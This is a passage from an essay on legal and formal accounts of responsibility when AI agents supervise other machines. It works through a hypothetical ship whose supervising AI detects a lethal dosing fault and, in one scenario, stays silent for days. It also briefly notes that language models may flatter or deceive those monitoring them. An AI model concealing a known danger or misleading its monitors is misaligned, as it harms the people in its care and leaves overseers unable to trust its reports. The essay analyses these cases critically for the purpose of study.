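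Under present law, the responsible person or company is liable after the act, not the AI. An AI agent may know a great deal of law from books, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes, but it cannot be sanctioned. The table treats the AI as if it were a person, and a wrong dose from the unit as if it were a nurse's mistake, though no court would do either.

| Ground | Test | Death on day 1 | Death on day 4 | Death on day 8 |
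|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | The superior had effective control, knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or report | Nobody, unless someone missed a warning | The AI | The crew, and the AI if it could still stop the unit |
| Employer liability | An employee did wrong in the course of the job | Nobody, if a careful nurse would have made the same mistake | The company | The company |
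| Subagency | An agent appointed someone to do part of its job, and that person did it badly | The AI, if it guaranteed the result | The AI | The AI, though the company's own crew knew |
| Complicity by omission | Someone knew of a wrong and had the duty and the power to stop it | Nobody | The AI | The AI and the crew |

### Command responsibility

The doctrine developed through war-crimes trials. After the Second World War an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita because he had not controlled troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines, but it left unclear how much he had to know. The modern rule is more exact. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

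1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
2. they did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to;
4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

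Article 28 is more lenient towards civilian superiors than towards military commanders. Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control.

Effective control means real power rather than rank. The Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal distinguished legal authority from effective control in a judgment reproduced by Case Matrix Network. A commander can even answer for troops who were only temporarily under him if he really controlled them when they committed the crimes. On the ship, the AI has this power through its stop command and the crew has it through the manual switch, without which the captain's rank would not be enough.

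No court could apply Article 28, as it stands, to the ship. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and only for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. These crimes generally require intent and knowledge, which a broken machine doesn't have. The rule is still a good model for moral judgement because it was written for people who did not do the harm themselves but had power over those who did.

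If an officer signed for an inspection that never took place, the two knowledge tests give different results for day 1. He would be responsible under the military test, because he should have known of the fault, but not under the civilian test unless he chose to ignore a warning. The officers of a passenger ship are civilians, so the more lenient test would apply to them. But an AI that receives every reading from the unit and can stop it at any second has more control over its subordinate than any general has over an army, which is a reason to judge it by the stricter military test.

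On day 4 the AI meets every element of the test except that it isn't a person. On day 8 the crew meets them too. The AI's position has improved by then because it has told the crew, and reporting is one of the measures in Article 28. But a commander must take *all* necessary and reasonable measures, so a warning is not enough if the AI could also have stopped the unit. If the crew had ordered it to leave the unit on, the AI might plead superior orders. Under Article 33, this plea succeeds only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The plea might succeed if the crew gave the order because other patients needed the unit, but it would fail if they gave it to avoid embarrassment.

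Article 28 leaves it somewhat unclear what the commander is guilty of. It holds commanders responsible for their forces' crimes, but only as a result of their own failure, so the AI could be answering either for the killing on day 4 or for very bad supervision. American judges at Nuremberg leaned towards the second reading when they required a personal failing by the commander.

### Employer liability

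Lawyers often call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". The employer pays for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe related rules in American law. A business can be directly liable for negligent selection, if it hired someone without proper checks, and for negligent supervision, if it failed to monitor them. It is usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors. Courts tell a contractor from an employee by looking at the contract and at how much control the business actually exercised.

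Employers, not supervisors, are vicariously liable for what employees do wrong. A head nurse does not employ the nurses under her, so she answers only for how she supervised them, and the hospital pays for what they did. By analogy, the shipping company would answer for both the AI and the dosing unit, and the AI would not answer vicariously for the unit.

An employer can be liable on this ground without being at fault, but only if the employee was at fault. If a nurse gives the wrong medicine because the factory mislabelled the bottle, she has not been careless, so her hospital owes nothing on this ground. The death on day 1 is probably like that. A doctor who stayed silent as the AI did on day 4 would be at least negligent, so the company would have to pay if the law treated the AI as an employee. On day 8 the company would have to pay even if the law did not treat the AI that way, because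 the crew are employees who knew the unit was faulty and left it running.

The pretence matters because an agency relationship normally needs both sides to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model cannot consent to act for anyone. The survey *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports two ways round this. The legal scholar Lior would apply *respondeat superior* to AI by analogy, with strict liability, and would allow several principals at once, such as the developer and the deploying company. Another proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, without making them legal persons. The survey objects that this discussion relies on common-law ideas and leaves out most of the world's other legal systems.

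Families can get compensation more easily through product liability. The European Union's revised directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a producer is strictly liable even for a defect that arises from what the system learned after deployment. A family could therefore argue that an AI that detects a lethal fault and doesn't report it is a defective product. If the family shows damage and the company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, such as logs, the court presumes the defect. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

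Gabison and Xian explain why developers resist this solution. One reason to make developers pay is that they often know best whether a system has a dangerous defect and can fix it most cheaply. But they can't foresee every use customers will find for the system, so they would be accepting a risk they can't measure. A developer that sold a general-purpose AI might reasonably complain if a shipping company put it in sole charge of the medicines.

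### Subagency

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. Agents often delegate part of their work. If a shipping agent hires a local firm to unload cargo as part of a job it has taken on, the firm is a subagent, and the shipping agent answers to the cargo's owner for what the firm does. If the shipping agent only finds the firm and the owner hires it directly, the firm and the shipping agent are fellow agents, and the shipping agent answers only for choosing the firm carelessly.

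This distinction makes subagency a poor fit for the ship. The company installed both machines, so the unit looks more like the AI's colleague than someone the AI hired. The doctrine fits better when a lead agent creates its own helpers, as in Anthropic's research product, or picks them from a marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues describe nearly the same rule for AI agents. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. When C's work fails, A holds B liable even if B blames C, and B seeks recourse from C.

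This rule doesn't depend on knowledge, so it can give a different verdict on day 1. Suppose the AI had chosen the dosing unit itself. A contract could make the AI answer for any wrong dose, even one that no care would have prevented, just as a builder who guarantees a roof must repair it if a roofer's tiles are faulty. This would not make the AI blameworthy, but it would owe the company a remedy, which in practice its operator or developer would have to provide.

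The debt is owed to the company, not to the dead passenger's family. The rules of subagency determine who reimburses whom after the family has sued. By day 8 even the company's claim to reimbursement is weak, because its own crew had known of the fault for three days and had let the work continue.

### Complicity by omission

Someone who watches a crime may be an accomplice if they have a duty and the power to stop it, though a mere bystander usually is not. The standard example in English law is a car's owner who sits beside a friend as he drives dangerously. The owner has the right to tell him to slow down, and if she knows how he is driving and says nothing, her silence can count as encouragement.

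An accomplice has to know what is going on, so nobody is an accomplice on day 1, including an officer who skipped an inspection, and neither are the crew on day 4. International criminal law is narrower still. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires a person who aids a crime to do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and nobody on the ship wanted passengers to die.

Complicity also requires a wrongdoer, and the dosing unit cannot be one. The crew therefore committed a wrong of their own by leaving it on until day 9, and a prosecutor would ask whether they had killed through gross negligence. Complicity becomes relevant only if the AI can do wrong. If it can, the crew and the AI might each be complicit in the other's wrong, since from day 5 each knew the other was leaving a dangerous machine running, and the crew could have overruled the AI.

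### Another agent or a part

All four grounds apply only if the supervisor and the subordinate are separate agents. A surgeon is directly, rather than vicariously, responsible for what she does with her hand, because it is part of her. Likewise, if the dosing unit is part of the AI, giving the wrong dose is the AI's own act.

This changes less on day 1 than on day 4, because people are not to blame for a hand that jerks in a seizure they had no reason to foresee. On day 4, the AI gave a passenger medicine with a hand it knew was faulty, rather than merely failing to stop somebody else as a supervisor. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and they would have to judge the AI more harshly if the unit were part of it, even though the machines would have behaved the same way.

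Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from the use of a subroutine, a fixed piece of code that another program calls. Delegation hands over some authority along with the task. By this standard the dosing unit is a part or a tool, since it measures out what the AI orders and decides nothing. If the unit could question or refuse a prescription, it would be more like a second agent. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because supervision is needed only when the subordinate can make choices.

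*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent built on a language model more finely, into the coordinating program, the model and the tools, and reserves the word "agent" for the coordinating program. It holds that program responsible for accepting the model's recommendations, however inappropriate, and for rejecting false results from the tools, because the program receives what the others send. This is useful advice about where to put a safety check, but it is an odd account of blame, since the coordinating program may be ordinary software that understands less than the model whose advice it accepts. The program also could not have rejected the unit's work on day 1, when nothing suggested that the dose was wrong.

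Copies are harder to classify. Suppose the AI starts a second copy of the same language model and puts it in charge of the dosing. The two copies have had identical training, so whatever made one slow to report a fault would make the other slow too. That is a reason to treat them as a single agent. But they have different instructions and records, and identical twins with the same upbringing are still two people. If the second copy detected the fault on day 2 and did not report it, the first would be as ignorant as the crew, and it would be unfair to blame it for something only the other copy knew.

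Whether copies count as one agent seems to depend on whether they share information and control, not on whether they resemble each other. The bodies of the *Justice of Toren*, in Leckie's novel, are plausibly one agent while the ship's mind connects them, and the surviving body becomes someone else when the connection is gone. Awkwardly, this means the number of agents on the ship could change whenever a network link failed. Another reason not to treat copies as independent is that one is a poor check on the other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. A company that uses one copy to supervise another has less supervision than it appears to have, and it can know this in advance.

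#### Counting agents for liability

Some recent legal work counts AI agents by authority or by ownership, which avoids the question of what an agent is. *Law at the Speed of AI* defines a "collection" as an AI agent together with all the agents acting under authority derived from it, including "replicants", which are agents that other AI agents created. One responsible person would answer for the whole collection, so it wouldn't matter whether a second copy of an agent was part of the first or a separate agent. This is hard to apply in practice because AI agents can now create others without registration or any record of the authority they act under. *Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that a single agent working at machine speed is already more than one person can supervise, and a collection would give that person more agents to supervise.

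*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) borrows from company law instead. When employees jointly cause a loss, the law can hold the firm liable as a single entity without working out what each of them contributed. A group of AI agents could have a similar legal structure. The comparison is attractive for compensation, but a firm is registered and has assets and directors, and somebody would have to set up the equivalents for a group of agents. The paper still calls for investigators to be able to identify each agent that contributed to a dangerous action, because a firm that doesn't know which part failed is likely to have to pay for the same failure again.

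Neither method works well for a case in *Operational Agency* (2026). AI agents from many owners now interact on shared platforms, where an agent might pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others. The resulting harm might not be traceable to any one person's choices. On the ship, by contrast, one company operates everything, so the number of agents hardly affects who pays. The number would matter more if three separate companies owned the unit, the AI and the model inside it.

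### Answering for a machine without being to blame

Perhaps nobody is at fault for the death on day 1 under any of these tests. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame for harm done by an autonomous machine, but argues that some people must still take responsibility for it. Goetze's example is a child at a family dinner who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may not have been able to prevent it, but they should still apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have failed to understand something about being parents.

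Goetze calls the parents' relation to the act *moral entanglement*. It arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends. In this case, nobody can say exactly where the parents' influence stops and the child's will begins. Someone entangled with a harm has reasons to do what a guilty person ought to do, such as apologise, make repairs and explain. If the entanglement is strong, these reasons become obligations.

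The people who build autonomous machines are entangled with them in this way. Even when a system learns for itself, they choose the training data, design the rewards and decide when training is finished. Goetze would therefore say that the engineers behind the dosing unit owe something to the first passenger's family, even if no engineer could have foreseen the fault. Kiener asks for less, an honest explanation from everyone involved. For Goetze, the duty stays with humans. Goetze compares retraining a harmful system to retraining a dangerous dog, which protects people but does not hold the dog responsible.

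The gravy example is convincing, and it explains why it would be offensive for the manufacturer to shrug off the harm. Goetze's measure of how strong an entanglement is seems less convincing. On this account, entanglement is stronger when the role that connects a person to the harm is more central to who they are, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. An engineer devoted to her profession would then owe the family more than a colleague who did the same work on the same unit purely for the salary. But caring less about the profession should not reduce what an engineer owes. It would be better to measure entanglement by how much a person shaped the machine's behaviour, as Goetze's own description of training data and rewards suggests.

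By that measure, the crew is only weakly entangled with the death on day 1. They neither built nor chose the unit, though they worked with it every day. They would have some reason to help the family and explain what happened. A lawyer might worry that an apology from an innocent person sounds like a confession, so the crew could say they were sorry for the death without claiming to have caused it.

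### Porter's argument from delegation

Entanglement gives people duties after a harm but leaves nobody responsible for the harm itself. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces that responsibility back to humans. In one of her examples, Jacinta's self-driving car takes a detour along a street lined with trees. When a small child runs out, the trees' striped shadows delay the car's sensors. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but too late, and it hits the child. Jacinta had neither control nor knowledge at the moment of the crash. Porter argues that this does not free her of responsibility, because delegating a task means giving up control of it. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting also stops controlling how the assistant does it.

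In Porter's analysis, delegation has three features. The principal deliberately starts the task, the proxy performs it in the principal's place, and the principal has authorised the proxy to do so. When all three are present, the principal is as responsible for the results as if she had acted personally. Starting something is not enough to make a person responsible in this way. For example, a person who sets up a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder, because nobody was playing on the organiser's behalf.

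Jacinta is one of several principals, because the decision to delegate to a self-driving car is made at three levels. She hands over the driving, regulators approve the car for the road, and developers set limits on the choices it can make. The crash is attributable to people at each level. Attributability in this sense has fewer conditions than in Porter's later framework with colleagues, which requires that the person could have foreseen the result.

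Attributability makes people open to moral appraisal, but it is not enough to make them blameworthy. The principals are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk it imposed on others. On the ship, if the AI and the unit gave passengers far better care than a small ship could otherwise provide, the company may have been right to accept a small risk of a death like the one on day 1. If the company used them to save a nurse's wages, it is to blame for that death even though it could not have predicted the fault.

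This treats day 1 better than a verdict of pure accident does, because an accident in a badly justified scheme is not just bad luck. But Porter's principle is very broad. It covers all the consequences of the machine's outputs, whereas employers are liable only for what employees do in the course of the job. By not reporting a lethal fault, the AI did something its principals would never have authorised. One can reply that they authorised it to manage the medicines and that it was managing them, badly, on day 4. That is probably right for the ship, though it would be less convincing if the AI had used its access for something unrelated to medicine.

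Porter writes mainly about humans who delegate to machines, whereas on the ship one machine gives orders to another. Her principle extends to this case fairly easily, since the company approved both machines and the relation between them. It is harder to extend to an AI that chooses its own helpers while it works, because no human authorised the particular helper. A general permission to delegate might be enough, as when a manager tells an assistant to hire whomever she needs, but the authorisation weakens with each handover.

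### Liability along a chain of AI agents

A user cannot reasonably check an agent that is five handovers down the chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against its subagents' failures, or stop and ask the human for new authority.

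An AI without money cannot insure anybody, so its operator would have to back the promise to pay. One way might be the bonds that Tomašev and colleagues also suggest, where an agent deposits money before it starts work and loses it if the work fails.

If the ship had a firebreak at the point where the AI hands a prescription to the dosing unit, the AI could accept liability and carry on. All three deaths would still happen, but the families would know who was liable. If the AI had to ask the crew instead, they would have said yes on day 1, because nobody knew of the fault then. The firebreak would save the second passenger only if detecting a fault also forced the AI to stop and ask. That rule would suit this case better than a checkpoint at each handover.

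More checkpoints would not necessarily help. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for tasks that nobody can undo, which would include giving a lethal dose. But they also warn that people who get too many requests start to approve them without looking. A crew member who approved three hundred doses a day with no means of checking them would be in what they call, using Madeleine Elish's term, a "moral crumple zone", where her role would be to absorb the blame.

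#### What an orchestrator can see

An agent that accepts liability for its subagents needs some idea of what they are doing, but often has very little. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a principal sees an AI agent through the traces it leaves and cannot directly observe its internal condition, so monitoring reduces losses but does not eliminate them. Gabison and Xian write that language models may flatter or deceive the people monitoring them, which makes those traces less trustworthy.

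The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, argues that current rules assume one developer, one deployer and one user. Suppose the ship's AI passes each prescription to a second company's dose calculator, which consults a third company's drug-information agent. The AI selected the calculator only a moment earlier, and no human chose the combination. The shipping company may not know the third company exists.

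Srinivasan reviews the legal doctrines that might apply. The rule on component parts assumes a manufacturer that chose fixed parts in advance, but here the parts were assembled automatically during the job. Employer liability requires a principal who authorised the act, and that authorisation ends at the first handover nobody approved. A court could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but it would need evidence of what each agent contributed. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out that defence for all three companies but doesn't settle how they should divide the damages.

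Her answer is that regulators should require a log at every handover showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that can be traced to a developer, since even a perfect log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it describes. The American standards body NIST started work on agent identity in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do, but no law yet requires companies to use them in this way. Tomašev and colleagues would add signed receipts, so that B passes C's signed record to A along with its own work, and A checks both the work and whether B verified what C did.

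Records only partly answer the objection. They would let a court reconstruct the chain and give each company a reason to watch its own agents, but they would not by themselves have warned anyone on the ship. The AI's log from day 2 would show a detected fault, but no human read it for three days. A message log also shows what one agent told another, but not why an agent kept quiet. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that even with complete records, working out which earlier actions produced an outcome is hard for a single agent and harder for many.

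Courts therefore need a rule for cases that the records leave open. Srinivasan's options include making each company liable for the whole loss, dividing the loss in proportion to fault, and presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The presumption suits day 4, when the coordinating AI had the one fact that mattered. It is harsher in the day 1 case, where the developer would have to pay for another company's faulty machine and then recover the money from that company. Still, the developer can find out whose machine failed much more easily than a bereaved family can. For the death on day 8, the developer could at least partly rebut the presumption by producing the message in which its AI warned the crew.

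## Formal models of who could have prevented the harm

To divide a loss among several companies, a court needs to know which of them could have prevented it. Computer scientists have defined this question precisely enough to answer it by calculation, at least in small cases. Their definitions use only choices, outcomes and sometimes beliefs, so they apply to machines as easily as to people.

### The counterfactual definition

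Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call an agent *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if:

1. the outcome occurred, and
2. the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

One formal model is based on a real accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. In the model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so under the model he is the only person responsible for his injury.

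This is a strange verdict on a man who was trying to obey the law, and it depends on which choices the model includes. If the lorry driver had been following too closely, he would also be responsible in a larger model that included that decision. Similarly, a model of the dosing-unit case that starts when the AI detects the fault leaves out the company's decision to put one AI in charge of the medicines.

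Jiang and Naumov base the definition on the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. They credit this principle to Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it. Under the counterfactual definition, unlike under Frankfurt's own view, a crew that leaves the unit on without knowing that the switch is broken is not responsible for the death.

### Gaps and diffusion in a small decision tree

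In these models, a *responsibility gap* is a bad outcome for which no single agent is counterfactually responsible. Philosophers use the same term for a gap that arises from doubts about whether a machine can be blamed. *Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when two or more agents are counterfactually responsible for the same outcome.

A gap arises in a variant of the example where the ship's dosing unit can check itself for faults and the AI has no stop command. Three agents act in turn, and each knows what the earlier ones did. The unit either reports its fault or stays silent. The AI can warn the crew only if the unit has reported, and a crew member can switch the unit off only if the AI's warning has unlocked the switch. The passenger therefore lives only if the unit reports the fault, the AI warns the crew, and the crew member switches the unit off.

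| Unit | AI | Crew member | Passenger | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible at a higher order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Warns | Switches off | Lives | – | – |
| Reports | Warns | Leaves it on | Dies | The crew member | – |
| Reports | Stays silent | Either choice | Dies | Nobody | The AI (second order) |
| Stays silent | Either choice | Either choice | Dies | Nobody | The unit (third order) |

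When the AI stays silent after a report, there is a responsibility gap. The crew member can do nothing because the switch is locked. The AI could have warned the crew member, but the crew member might have ignored the warning, so it would not have guaranteed the passenger's survival. The unit has already done all it could.

It seems wrong for the AI to escape responsibility because someone else might have failed later. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition, "seeing to it", under which an agent is responsible if its action guaranteed the bad outcome. The AI's silence did guarantee the death, so this definition leaves no gap. Their example is a prisoner on death row who can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If both refuse and he turns out to be innocent, each has guaranteed his execution, even though neither could have guaranteed his rescue alone.

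Diffusion occurs if the ship's engineers change the wiring so that the unit, the AI and the crew member can each stop the treatment alone. Any of them could then have guaranteed the passenger's survival, so all three are responsible if she dies. In the original dosing-unit case, the same is true of the AI and the crew on day 8.

Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion as a defect, because each agent can blame the others or wait for them to act. But the new wiring makes the passenger much safer. If each agent independently fails one time in ten, a faulty unit kills her 27 per cent of the time when all three must act, and 0.1 per cent of the time when any one is enough. Diffusion would have to make the agents far less reliable to cancel this advantage. Requiring all three to act again, just to make blame easier to assign, would be a serious mistake.

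Changing the order in which agents act can sometimes remove a gap without causing diffusion. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles turn up in three different colours and are out of the competition. If they chose their costumes at the same time, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first and the men saw her choice, both men could have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible, since she could have matched either man. Changing the order does not help in the prisoner example, because the board and the governor must both agree whoever goes first. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that for some other kinds of group decision, a procedure is free of gaps only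 if it gives one agent the whole decision at some point.

### Responsibility for there being a gap

If a member of a conference committee fails to review an assigned paper, that member is responsible. If nobody was assigned to review it, no one is responsible for the missing review, but the committee's chair seems responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025) use this example in *Higher-Order Responsibility* to introduce *second-order responsibility*, which is counterfactual responsibility for a gap. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there may also be a second-order gap, for which someone may be responsible at the third order.

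The last column of the table applies this idea. If the AI had given a warning, either the passenger would have lived or the crew member would have been responsible for her death. The AI could therefore have guaranteed that there was no gap, so it is second-order responsible. When the unit stays silent, nothing the AI or the crew member does can avoid the gap. The unit could have avoided this second-order gap by reporting, so it is third-order responsible.

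The definitions are short in symbols. Let γ be a statement that is true when the outcome is acceptable, and let vᵢ stand for the choice of agent i, where agents 1 to n act in order. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Agent i is counterfactually responsible when this formula is true:

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The outcome was unacceptable, but given what the earlier agents did, agent i had a choice that would have made it acceptable whatever the later agents chose. Diffusion means that Rᵢ is true of at least two agents. A gap means that it is true of none:

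G = ¬γ ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ

Second-order responsibility has the same form, with the gap in place of the bad outcome:

R²ᵢ = G ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ ¬G

Higher orders repeat this step with the gap that remains. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n agents acts once in a fixed order, and at least one combination of choices is acceptable, then for every bad outcome some agent is responsible at order n or lower. The proof works backwards from an acceptable combination. If all the agents before the last one followed it, the last agent could have prevented the harm by following it too. If only the agents before the last two followed it, the second-last agent could have followed it too, and then either the harm would not have happened or the last agent would have been responsible for it. The same reasoning extends back to the first agent.

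Higher-order responsibility gives a better answer here than the usual alternative, which blames the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. When the AI stays silent, that alternative blames both the AI and the crew member, although the crew member had no usable switch. But "responsible for the gap" is an odd description of what the AI did wrong. Its silence is objectionable because a passenger died, and would be just as objectionable if someone else could be blamed for the death.

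The theorem counts the machines as agents, so it does not refute philosophers such as Matthias and Sparrow. If only humans can be responsible and the AI's silence is a fixed fact about the situation, the crew member has no choice that saves the passenger, no acceptable combination is left, and the theorem no longer applies. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. To represent this, a modeller would have to add those people and their earlier choices.

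### How hard it is to check a system

Anyone can check a tree with three agents by hand. Thirty agents with two choices each have more than a billion combinations, so an engineer would want a program that worked from a compact formula instead. Jiang and Naumov's two papers show how difficult this is in general:

- Deciding whether a mechanism is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete.
- Deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete.
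- Deciding whether it is free of both is Π₂-complete.
- Deciding whether responsibility up to order m closes every gap is Π₂ₘ₊₁-complete.

A Π₂ problem asks whether for every X there is some Y with a certain property. A Π₃ problem adds another "for every", and each higher number adds one more alternation. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Computer scientists know no efficient method for solving such problems in general, and most believe that none exists. Surprisingly, checking for gaps and diffusion together is in a lower class than checking for gaps alone.

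These results concern the worst case. The ship's reporting chain would be easy to analyse even with a thousand agents because its structure is regular, but a company whose AI agents choose their own helpers has less reason to expect such regularity. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers will have to build accountability into their systems, because they can't get it by generating designs at random and testing them.

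### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility*, whereas counterfactual responsibility is all or nothing. If an agent's choice is a cause of the outcome, its degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that choice decides the outcome. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Any one voter's choice would have decided the result only if five of the others had voted the other way, making it 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has degree 1. These six degrees add up to 6 rather than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility.

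For the death on day 8, the AI and the crew each have degree 1, because either could have stopped the unit alone. If stopping it had required both of them to turn a key and neither did, each would have degree 1/2. Under the counterfactual definition, that case has a gap, because neither could guarantee that the other would turn a key. But a defendant probably couldn't use a degree of 1/2 to halve the damages. As Chockler and Halpern point out, American courts often refuse to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility even when another also caused the injury, and may let the victim recover the whole loss from whichever of them can pay.

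Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that it ignores the number of groups through which an agent could have changed the outcome. For example, stopping the unit might require the captain's key and either the AI's or an engineer's. If nobody turns a key, all three have degree 1/2, although no stop was possible without the captain. The paper recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each agent adds to a group over every order in which the group could form. This would give the captain 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

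*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this method to cases that involve chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first car's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if the second car does not. The first car's responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for that part.

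The same calculation would apply to an AI with a fairly reliable stop command and a crew with an unreliable switch. It is reasonable to expect more of whoever can stop the component more reliably. But a company could then reduce its AI's share of responsibility by giving it a less reliable stop command, so the model should also include the company's choice of equipment.

### Degrees of blame

An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. To account for this knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in all the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have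 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose that before the supervising AI detects the fault, it puts the chance of a lethal dose at 1 in 10,000. If the dose is lethal and nobody else steps in, the AI's degree of responsibility is 1, because it could have stopped the unit. If the dose is harmless, its degree of responsibility is 0, because there is no death. Its degree of blame for letting the unit run is therefore 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.0001. Suppose that after it detects the fault, it puts the chance at 0.3. The crew knows nothing and will not step in, so the AI's degree of blame on day 4 is 0.3, which is 3,000 times higher.

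By day 8 the AI has warned the crew. Suppose that after two deaths it puts the chance of a lethal dose at 0.5, but the chance that the crew will leave the unit on at only 0.1. Its degree of blame falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although the danger has grown. It deserves some credit for the warning, but its degree of blame would fall just as much if it had merely assumed that someone else would act, which is the excuse that makes diffusion of responsibility dangerous.

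Chockler and Halpern partly remedy this by recalculating blame using the beliefs the agent ought to have had. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has degree of blame 0 if it kills such a patient, but a lawyer can argue that he should have known. By day 8 the crew had ignored the AI's warning for three days, so perhaps the AI should have put the chance of further inaction at 0.9, which would raise its degree of blame to 0.45. If the AI had skipped a check that would have revealed the fault before day 1, the same correction would raise its blame for the first death from 0.0001 to about 0.3. The formula doesn't determine which beliefs the AI ought to have had, and the lawyers' dispute would probably be about those beliefs.

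A degree of blame also doesn't measure how badly someone behaved. A doctor who knowingly and for no good reason left a patient on a machine with a 30 per cent chance of killing her would be reckless, and we wouldn't measure his guilt by that percentage.

### Duty and intention

None of these formulas contains a duty to act, so a passing cleaner who had the same beliefs as the AI and could have pulled the plug would receive the same degree of blame, even though only the AI was in charge of the patients. The yellow-light example shows how much the missing duty matters.

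Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions. By those definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he did wrong also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. The crew might have left the dosing unit on because two other patients would have died without it, or because nobody could be bothered to switch it off. The crew's degree of blame for the passenger's death would be the same in both cases, and even if someone in the crew had wanted her dead.

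A modeller could partly solve this by changing γ so that an outcome is acceptable only if the other patients also survive. If somebody would have died whatever anyone did, no combination of choices leads to an acceptable outcome, and nobody is responsible at any order. That is reasonable for a genuine dilemma, but the model still leaves out why the crew chose as it did.

### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues give duty a larger place in their diagrams, which they use to analyse an invented accident. An operator on shore controls a cargo ship that has no crew. She sees that it is about to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before she can send a command, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Heavy rain and salt on the camera lenses prevent its collision-avoidance AI from detecting the other vessel. The people aboard that vessel expect the ship to follow the rules for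 avoiding collisions and cannot contact it. Several of them die in the collision.

Porter and colleagues build the diagram in stages:

1. They choose the consequence to explain, here the fatal collision and not the oil spill that also followed.
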